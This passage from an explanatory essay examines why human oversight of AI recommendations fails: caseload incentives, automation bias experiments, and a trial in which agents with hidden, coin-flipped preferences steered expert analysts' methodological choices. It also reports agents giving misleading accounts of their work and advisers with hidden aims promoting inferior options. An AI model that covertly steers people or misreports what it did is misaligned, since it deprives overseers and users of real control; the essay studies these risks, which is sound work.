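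The model leaves out the applicant. It assumes the employer cares about getting the right answer, but an agency under pressure to clear a backlog may care more about speed. The agency and the officer could then both be content for the officer to approve cases without reading them, and only the applicants would lose.

### Caseloads, blame and rare errors

The officer with forty cases to clear in a four-hour morning has six minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes fifteen minutes, each file she reads uses up the time for two and a half cases. Time pressure like this raises the cost of checking. If the cost triples from 10 to 30, the error rate below which she stops reading also triples, to 5 percent. A quota for closed cases has the same effect, because careful reading appears in the statistics only as fewer cases closed.

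Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among their main reasons why bosses lose control. They mention outside members of a thesis jury who do nothing until the finished thesis arrives, by which time they usually have to accept it. Gans's slides, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), raise the further possibility that judgement gets worse as one person monitors more. If so, an overloaded officer would have less time to read and would also catch fewer errors when she did.

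Rules about overriding recommendations can also discourage checking. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) gives the abstract of an essay by the law professor Thomas A. Smith, who worries about institutions that demand a justification only from people who depart from a recommendation. If officers can agree with a click but must write a memo to disagree, they will let small errors stand, even ones they notice, when correcting them takes more effort than it seems to be worth.

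Unequal blame would have a similar effect. If wrongly overriding the system and wrongly approving its recommendation bring the same blame, an officer should override whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overriding brings four times the blame, she should override only when she is at least 80 percent sure the recommendation is wrong, so she approves recommendations she is 70 percent sure are wrong. Reading the file is then less useful, because less of what she finds there can change her decision. For Carla, whose supervisor never consents to an override, reading has no practical use, and after a year of it she might reasonably start working like Ben.

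Smith argues that institutions punish overriding more, but doesn't measure whether they do. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) takes its title from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase for how blame for an automated system's failure can land on the nearest human. The article describes an interview study of 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management who had to explain and defend AI systems' decisions. People who expect blame for what they approve have some reason to read it first. But an override is visible straight away, while a wrong refusal may never come to light if the applicant doesn't appeal, so fear of blame probably encourages agreement more often than checking.

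Rare errors also make it harder to keep reading carefully. An officer who catches 60 percent of errors, working with a system that makes them in 1.67 percent of cases, finds one in every hundred files, or one every two and a half days at forty files a morning. In *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, Hembree (2026) reports that Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, thinks people who repeatedly approve AI actions do a good job at first, then "an okay job", and soon a poor one. Brandwine compares them to new emergency room staff, who respond to every alarm until repeated false alarms lead them to stop. His view comes from experience rather than an experiment, and Hembree points out that Amazon would profit if its customers dropped human approvals. But if boredom lowered the officer's catch rate in this way, say from 60 to 30 percent, checking would stop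 being worthwhile at an error rate of 3.33 percent instead of 1.67.

The officer's estimate of the error rate also depends on her own checking. If she checks badly and finds nothing, the system will look better to her than it is, which gives her a reason to check even less. Once she stops, she learns nothing more about the error rate. Suppose the benefit rules change and the system's error rate jumps from 1.6 to 5 percent. Checking would now be well worth her time, so her decision to stop, though reasonable when she made it, would now be a mistake. She would not find out unless she learned of it from complaints or someone else's audit.

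### Approving what an AI agent does

When an AI agent asks permission as it works, its user must decide many times an hour whether to read a request before approving it. Each request is probably harmless, and reading it interrupts work the user wants finished. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, the loss it causes is 1,000 times as great as the effort of reading a request, and reading catches 60 percent of harmful actions. Reading a request then prevents, on average, a loss only 0.6 times as great as the effort it takes, so the user is better off approving everything unread. After 700 such approvals, there is about an even chance that at least one harmful action has gone through.

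If an agent's request to delete a database looks like all its other requests, users can't tell that the stakes are high until they read it. Under the theory, users would read carefully when the stakes are high, but here they would need to know the stakes before deciding how carefully to read.

Users also look for easier ways to check. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are sensible if they catch nearly as much as a full reading would. They catch much less when an agent departs from its plan or gives a misleading account of what it did, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence of agents giving such accounts.

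In November 2026 the management scholar Nicolai Foss applied the distinction between formal and real authority to AI agents in an essay called *The Illusion of "a Human in the Loop"?* According to *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026), Foss started from the trial of agents with secretly assigned preferences described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). He compares an agent to a subordinate who gathers and analyses the information for an investment that a manager then formally approves. He grants that agents don't have incentives in the way subordinates do, and that following an agent's advice can be good.

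Foss thinks real oversight needs expertise, independent judgement and effective authority, which includes enough time and freedom from pressure to approve. Those are good conditions, but a reviewer could meet all of them and still not open the file. Ben had the time and the power to reject the recommendation, but he also needed a reason to think that reading this file was worth the effort.

Adding more reviewers may not supply that reason. Foss warns that three departments recommending the same investment may all have relied on the same AI system, in which case their approvals are not independent evaluations. Separately, Aghion and Tirole argue that when several bosses share the benefits of intervening, each has less reason to do it. A second signature in the benefits office could have a similar effect. If a colleague will read the file later and catch 60 percent of whatever the first officer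 misses, the first officer's reading prevents only 40 percent as many losses as it would if she worked alone. Reading is then worth her effort only if the system's error rate is above about 4.2 percent, instead of 1.67 percent. If the system is wrong in 3 percent of cases, an officer working alone would read the file, but two officers who each expect the other to read it would both sign it unread.

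## Automation bias: how a recommendation changes the reviewer's judgement

A benefits officer who opens every file may still not judge it independently. She usually sees the recommendation first, so she reads the evidence already knowing that the system recommends refusal. This can change what she notices and how much weight she gives it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants. Ben, who leaves files unopened because reading them is rarely worth the effort, need not have this bias. An officer who does have it makes a mistake in her reasoning, and she may make it even while reading the hospital letter.

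The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but adds that the bias's size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Following bad advice isn't enough to prove that someone has the bias, because a person who sensibly trusts a good adviser will sometimes be wrong along with the adviser, and might have made the same mistake alone.

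### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists who studied cockpit automation distinguished two kinds of mistake. An *error of omission* happens when someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. The officer makes one if she overlooks a gap in an applicant's work history because the benefits system, which normally flags such gaps, missed it. An *error of commission* happens when someone follows a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. She makes one if the system recommends refusal over two missed appointments and she refuses although the hospital letter is in the file.

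Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in a flight simulation study published in 1999. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) presented the results as a warning about cockpit design. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

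The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 81 or 82 percent on average when it was 94 percent. Yet they followed it even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be perfect, which is hard to explain as a sensible choice. Those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds, although they reported this feeling only afterwards.

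Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. An employer who looked only at total accuracy would keep the aid, and might never learn that it had made people much worse at noticing the events it missed.

A follow-up experiment by Skitka tested whether a second person would reduce errors. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which the co-pilot also watched the instruments but had multiplication problems to do. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. This fits the economic argument that a second signature may add little, though the co-pilots may have been too busy with the arithmetic to help.

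### Complacency and anchoring

Researchers call the failure to monitor automation closely enough *complacency*. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

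On this account, an officer can miss the gap in the work history without deciding that checking isn't worthwhile, because her attention has moved to something the system isn't handling, such as the ringing phone. She might also open the hospital letter but barely take it in, because she has already read on her screen that the applicant had no reason for missing the appointments. More time would probably help her catch the gap, but it might not help her take in the letter.

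*Anchoring* is more general than automation bias, because people's judgements move towards a figure they have just seen whether it comes from a machine, a person or pure chance. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes German legal professionals whose sentencing decisions moved towards the result of a dice roll, and estate agents whose valuations followed a manipulated listing price as closely as students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it.

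An officer who sets an overpayment close to the system's figure might have done the same if a clerk had written that figure on the file, which would be anchoring rather than automation bias. To separate the two, researchers can give two groups identical advice and tell only one group that it came from a machine.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, already labelled correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grader. The suggested mark was three points too low in the harsh version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and three points too high in the lenient version, where one answer was correct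 and the fair mark was 2.

When the harsh mark was attributed to a colleague, teachers' own marks differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.39 points. Attributing it to an AI instead widened this gap by about 0.30 points, or 22 percent, after statistical adjustment. Most of the remaining error therefore did not come from the AI label. Anchoring may explain some of it, but measuring how much would require a group that saw no suggested mark.

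In the lenient version, the gap was 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance. That estimate is imprecise, but a separate test combining both versions confirmed that the AI label mattered more when the mark was harsh. Nobody has shown that welfare officers behave this way, but if they did, the AI label would mainly make them less likely to overturn wrongful refusals.

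Goulas and colleagues think harshness made the AI look competent. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the effect, because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions. They also warn that the task was unusually easy, since anyone could work out the fair mark from the labelled answers. Time pressure and ambiguity in real marking might lead teachers to rely more on the AI or to judge more independently.

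Three experiments in the Netherlands found no automation bias of this kind. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. But the second experiment found *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

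The participants in those first two experiments were ordinary citizens. The third tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but it is hard to know whether officials had changed without a similar test from before the scandal.

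### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Many recent experiments on automation bias are in medicine, partly because researchers can write a case with a known diagnosis and then plant an error in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

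Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those with the flawed set scored 73.3 percent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with the flawed set. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice, and according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The effect on a physician who read a wrong recommendation was therefore probably larger than these differences.

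However, the trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, shows why such a group matters. When physicians saw a wrong AI suggestion, their diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 cases. When the wrong suggestion was hidden from them, their diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47. At that rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened anyway. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

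Bad advice can leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support made them far more likely to decide correctly, but incorrect support made them significantly less accurate than they were at the start. The review also reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify.

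*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians struggled to learn from experience that an AI system was wrong. The system sorted fictitious patients into those highly sensitive to a treatment and those barely sensitive to it. The physicians treated one patient after another and saw the results, which showed that both groups responded equally.

Evidence from ordinary clinical work is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations where the patient had first used a chatbot with notes from consultations where the patient had not. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying of the chatbot's assessments. It is weaker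 evidence about the rare errors that matter most for oversight, because the notes could look much the same on average even if a few doctors had followed a wrong assessment.

### Whether experience and training protect people

Experienced reviewers should be harder to mislead because they know more about what a correct answer looks like. Two radiology studies mostly support this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

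*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested nine radiologists with a commercial system that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Each radiologist read the same 20 brain scans with and without the system, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the system had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The table compares how experience affected the results in the two studies.

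| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong | False alarms confidently dismissed without seeing the AI's mark | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

The most experienced radiologists ignored the false aneurysm marks completely, but wrong suggestions about mammograms misled many of the most experienced readers. Kim and colleagues had only three radiologists at each experience level, so one unusually careful person could have changed the result. The three least experienced radiologists also gained the most from the system, which raised the share of real aneurysms they found from 69 percent to 100 percent.

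Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to order a follow-up for anything the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal consequences. Like Carla, they would be acting against their own judgement, so this caution wasn't bias. Counting follow-up scans couldn't distinguish them from a colleague whose judgement the AI had changed.

High skill may not protect reviewers with every tool. Requarth describes an earlier study of 50 professional mammography readers, in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six readers are too few to support a general rule, but the finding is a reason not to assume that the most skilled reviewers need the least protection.

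Training has had modest effects. Every physician in the Pakistani trial had taken the AI course, so the trial shows that such training doesn't make people immune, but not whether they would have done worse without it. Skitka's follow-up experiment compared different instructions. Students who had learned about omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.84 for students with the ordinary training. Telling students that they *must* verify the aid's instructions made no reliable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Nothing in the experiment reduced errors of omission. Even the best-trained group followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions, which is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias.

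Studies conflict on whether warnings reduce the influence of AI bias. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a set of experiments from April 2026, people who had been warned absorbed less of an AI system's bias. In one experiment, 93 percent of them reported noticing errors, compared with 82 percent of those who had not been warned. But Requarth describes a study in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes on contentious issues such as the death penalty, and warnings made no difference. The tasks may explain the conflict, since people classifying samples in the experiments could compare the AI's answer with what they saw, while a question about the death penalty has no correct answer to check against.

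### Following advice too little

People also reject good advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to choose between a statistical algorithm's forecasts and a human forecaster's. People who had seen the algorithm perform were less willing to rely on it, even if they had watched it outperform the human. The paper also found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

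The forecasters were in a different situation from Skitka's students in the flight simulation, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The forecasters had seen the errors and were choosing which method to use. The students already had the aid and had to act on its instructions quickly while doing other things. A benefits officer is usually closer to the students' position, because she didn't choose the system and may never find out which of its recommendations were wrong. But if a newspaper reported several of its mistakes, she might start to distrust it more than its record justified.

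*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This could help people benefit from good forecasts, but it might also lead an officer who can reword a refusal letter to accept the refusal more readily. The experiments concerned forecasting and didn't test decisions like the officer's.

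Professionals can give an AI system too little weight without disliking it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, but more context about the case did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, which is a mistake when both depend on the same evidence. For example, a blurred scan can mislead both the radiologist and the AI, so their agreement is much less reassuring than agreement between two people who examined the patient separately.

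Under-following also appears in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study of clinicians diagnosing ear diseases from images. When the AI disagreed with a clinician's initial diagnosis, otology professors accepted its recommendation 66 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for senior residents and 80 percent for junior ones. But when the professors rejected the recommendation, their final diagnosis was correct in only 11 of 26 cases. Across all groups, clinicians changed 384 wrong diagnoses to right ones after AI support and 46 right ones to wrong ones, so general advice to trust the system less could easily have done more harm than good.

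### When following is a mistake, and who is deciding

A recommendation deserves more weight the more accurate the system is relative to the reviewer. Suppose an officer answering a yes-or-no question is right 80 percent of the time on her own, the system is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the system is right in 0.95 × 0.20, or 19 percent, of cases, and only the officer is right in 0.05 × 0.80, or 4 percent. When they disagree, the system is therefore right 19 times out of 23, or about 83 percent of the time, so she should follow the system if she knows nothing else about the case.

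If the system is right only 70 percent of the time, then by the same calculation it is right in 14 of every 38 disagreements, or 37 percent, and she should keep her own view. In the mammogram study, the last 40 suggestions were right 70 percent of the time, but the radiologists had just seen ten correct ones in a row. Some of their deference may have been a reasonable response to that misleading start. The flight-simulation students had no good reason to defer, because they also had instruments that were never wrong.

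Reviewers are most likely to follow a system's recommendations too readily when they are busy or inexperienced, rarely see its errors, and would find its output hard to check. They are more likely to reject sound recommendations when they have seen the system fail or have already formed a view of their own. The same reviewer could do both, accepting a wrong recommendation to refuse in an unfamiliar kind of case and rejecting a sound one in a kind she thinks she knows well.

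An officer who follows wrong advice against the evidence has real options, and her decision affects the outcome. But she partly lacks an assessment of her own, because evidence that should change her judgement doesn't change it enough. This is usually a matter of degree. When given a harsh mark, the Greek teachers on average removed about half of the three-point error under either label. So they were doing much more than Ben does, but less than a careful reading of five labelled answers required.

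An officer who weighs the file and then rejects a sound recommendation has decided the case, even if badly. Exercising substantive agency doesn't guarantee accuracy, and it may leave an applicant worse off. But if one well-publicised error leads her to reject whatever the system recommends, the file influences her as little as it does Ben.

In selective adherence, a reviewer follows recommendations more readily for some groups of people than for others. Suppose an officer usually questions recommendations to refuse an applicant, but readily accepts them when the applicant belongs to a particular ethnic minority. She still reads the files, and her judgements settle the outcome. She might sincerely explain each of these refusals by pointing to missed appointments. But if she would disown that reason on seeing that she had excused missed appointments for all the other applicants, it isn't her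 own in the sense that substantive agency requires.

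## When the AI sets the options and supplies the reasons

A benefits officer can disagree with an AI system's recommendation to refuse a claim, because she can see it and the file may show that it is wrong. The system can also influence her earlier, through what it measures, which evidence it summarises and which options it lists, and there may be no error there for her to find.

Suppose her agency wants to know whether a training course for unemployed people is worth keeping, and she asks an AI agent to analyse the results. The agent reports that 58 percent of people who took the course found work within six months, compared with 50 percent of similar people who didn't. If it had counted only jobs that lasted a year, the figures might have been 30 and 31 percent. Both measures are sensible and the calculations are correct, but an officer would probably keep the course after seeing the first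 pair of figures and close it after seeing the second.

### Influence before the choice

How an agent summarises evidence can matter as much as what it measures. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) measured what AI models believed about several topics, then gave agents identical numbers under different framings. Agents reached positive conclusions most often when the framing matched the model's beliefs, and least often when it went against them. Giving weight to prior beliefs can be reasonable, since a surprising result needs stronger evidence than an expected one. But an officer who reads "the course appears effective" can't tell how much of that verdict comes from the data. The paper notes that people rarely ask or record what an agent believes.

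A shortlist removes options before the officer has considered them. If sixty courses are open to an applicant and the system shows the officer three, she may weigh those three carefully, but she has no say about the other fifty-seven. The same is true of employers who let software shortlist job candidates. Nobody could read sixty course descriptions for every applicant, and three good suggestions may serve an applicant better than a complete list. But if the system drops every course longer than three months, the applicant won't train as an electrician, even though no person decided against it.

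If the officer stops reading at the first acceptable option, whatever set the order determines which acceptable option she takes. A default has even more influence, because it takes effect if she does nothing. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When being a donor was the default, 82 percent agreed, compared with 42 percent when not being a donor was the default.

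AI agents make many such choices in the course of a long task. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that people mostly decided what to build while the agent decided how. This leaves the person in charge of the goal, but in the evaluation of the training course, deciding how includes deciding whether a job has to last a year to count, which determines the answer.

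### A trial with a hidden coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026, tested how far an agent's preferences can determine an expert's analysis. Participants mostly chose the option that their agent had secretly favoured. Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour using Claude Code to evaluate a fictional cooperative's advisory service for farms. The cooperative's board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3 or 4 percent, but never defined productivity. The analysts therefore had to make four decisions before making a recommendation, and each decision had two defensible answers.

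| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time at farms that joined and farms that didn't | Compare the farms' levels of productivity, adjusting for other differences |
| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled in the service | The cooperative's full membership |
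| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By how much each farm produces |
| What to recommend | Roll out the service | Discontinue it |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option but to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, each of the first four choices could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points. With a threshold of 3 or 4 percent, that was enough to change the answer.

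On those four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference the paper calls the flip rate. Assuming that nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin toss therefore determined about 72 percent of the decisions. In the other 28 percent, the analysts would have chosen the same option whichever way the coin fell. The agent favoured that option half the time, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of the 86 percent.

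Already having an opinion only partly protected analysts from the agent's influence. When the agent disagreed with their position, they switched 60 percent of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither research experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence, although a trial with 50 participants could easily miss a moderate difference.

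The agent had a much smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. Its preference moved the analysts' choices by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). It also made them 23 points more likely to recommend something that conflicted with their own estimate, but this too could have been chance. By that stage the analysts already had an estimate, and many seem to have followed it.

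However, the number depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis outside the registered plan, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 percent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service from the coin flips for those choices alone, compared with 61 percent by always guessing the more common recommendation. A new trial should check this result. If it holds up, an office could guard its final decisions against AI influence and still get the results that the AI's choice of methods produced.

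### How far the result carries

The hidden instructions probably increased the agent's influence, because an ordinary agent isn't told to take a side. But an ordinary agent isn't neutral either. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports a check in which an agent with no assigned preference picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. The trial can't show how strongly such an agent would argue for its choices, or how often analysts would follow them.

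The trial used a single task with invented data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. An agricultural economist might have had firmer views about yield per hectare. Lasser, a researcher at the University of Graz, suggests in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (2026) that people are easier to influence on tasks that matter less to them, and describes the trial's task as fairly low-stakes and value-neutral. On that view, a benefits officer with strong convictions about fairness would be harder to influence, at least on questions she recognised as being about fairness.

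Researchers register a plan before a trial so that they can't choose their analysis after seeing the results. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered theirs after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration matters little for the 72-point effect, which would be difficult to produce by picking a convenient analysis. There is more reason for caution about the 17-point effect on the recommendation, which was borderline.

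The agent also seems to have helped. Eleven other analysts did the task without AI, and IT之家 reports that 55 percent of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with the agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent. But these eleven chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or care, and 55 percent of eleven is only six analyses.

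*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), a small study of data-science work, points the other way. In it, 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent on a hiring test. Those who delegated more of the work finished more of it but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often gave up some progress to examine what the agent had done. The two findings are compatible if agents prevent common coding mistakes while making it easier for people to hand in work they don't understand.

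The two studies of flaws have little bearing on the four decisions in the farming task, where both answers were defensible. Researchers usually test for *appropriate reliance*, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Herdağdelen and colleagues observe that this standard assumes there is a right answer. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) worries that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgement calls that its author barely considered. For example, a supervisor who checked the officer's evaluation of the training course would find no mistakes.

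### Persuasion or deference

The analysts may have followed the agent because it gave them good reasons. It was honest, and it argued for options that a competent expert could choose. When a colleague's good argument changes someone's mind, people don't normally conclude that the colleague has taken over the decision. The analysts also remembered most of their choices accurately, and when the agent disagreed with a view they already had, they kept their view 40 percent of the time, so they weren't simply obeying the agent.

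The other possibility is *deference*, which means adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, without settling the question oneself. KIberblick reports that in 39 percent of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 77 percent, the agent stated its preference before the analysts had said anything, and many of them probably had no opinion at that point. Someone with no opinion and an hour to finish the work may well accept a plausible proposal without asking whether the reasons for it are good.

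The coin flip doesn't show which of these explanations is right. If there are good reasons for both options, a reasonable person who hears only one side could be persuaded of either. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. A persuaded analyst would then be like David, the officer who carefully read a one-sided case for refusal. She would have assessed the reasons she was given, but those reasons would have depended on the coin flip.

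A separate experiment shows that people will follow an AI adviser towards options that are worse for them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the work, by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. In the experiment, 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. These advisers shifted preferences by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, and at least three quarters of participants still called them helpful.

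The researchers had designed one option to be the best, so good reasons can't explain that shift, but bad ones might if participants considered the adviser's claims and believed them. The experiment makes the favourable interpretation of the Anthropic trial less reassuring, because people who respond to arguments can be responding to bad ones, but it doesn't refute that interpretation.

Changing the trial in a few ways would help to separate the two explanations.

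| Change to the trial | If analysts are weighing reasons | If analysts are deferring |
|---|---|---|
| The agent states a preference and gives no argument | They follow it much less often | They follow it about as often |
| The agent gives an obviously weak argument | They follow it less often | They follow it about as often |
| The agent makes the best case for both options, then states a preference | The preference matters much less | The preference matters nearly as much |
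| Analysts face a similar question later, without the agent | They apply the same reasoning where it fits | Their earlier choice predicts little |

The results would probably be mixed, since the same analyst might think hard about what to measure and approve the weighting with little thought. An analyst might also defer for a good reason, such as knowing that the agent is usually sound on statistics. The first change alone would still be informative, because if analysts followed a preference stated without reasons 80 percent of the time, the agent's arguments could not have had much influence on their choices.

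### Reasons supplied after the choice

When asked to explain their choices, 77 percent of the analysts in the trial repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Fifty-two percent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest.

These answers reveal less than they seem to, because an analyst could give the same answer whether she had been persuaded that yield per hectare is the better measure or had accepted the proposal without thinking. If she had been persuaded, she would naturally repeat the argument that persuaded her. Justifying a choice doesn't require saying who suggested it, and scientists often defend methods without naming the colleague who recommended them.

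Psychologists have found that people readily justify choices they never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In a few trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. In the rest, they explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected, and some cited features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

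The researchers called this *choice blindness*. They compared people's explanations for switched and unswitched photographs and found few differences in how specific, emotional or certain they were. A fluent and confident explanation is therefore weak evidence that the reasons in it produced the choice.

Choosing between faces was a matter of taste with little at stake, but Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found something similar with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They had 160 people rate statements in a survey on a trick clipboard, which then reversed the meaning of two of the statements. When asked to explain their ratings, 69 percent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had first said.

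Unlike these participants, the analysts in the Anthropic trial mostly knew which options they had chosen, and nobody switched their answers. If they were mistaken, it was about where the choice came from. Choice blindness doesn't prove that they made this mistake, but it shows that people can give reasons for a choice just as easily when those reasons played no part in it. An AI agent makes this even easier because it supplies the reasons along with the proposal.

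In a benefits office, an AI system might draft both the refusal of a claim and the paragraph explaining it. If a supervisor later asks the officer why she refused the claim, she can give a clear, relevant answer that she believes, whether she weighed the case herself or only read the paragraph.

### Many approvals, one model

When many people work with the same model, its preferences can produce agreement that looks independent. Suppose ten analysts separately answer a question with two equally defensible answers. If each is equally likely to choose either, the chance that at least nine agree is about 2 percent, so a board would reasonably take such agreement as evidence. Now suppose they all use a model that favors the same answer each time, and they follow it 86 percent of the time. The chance that at least nine agree rises to 58 percent. If they followed it only 70 percent of the time,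 the chance would still be 15 percent.

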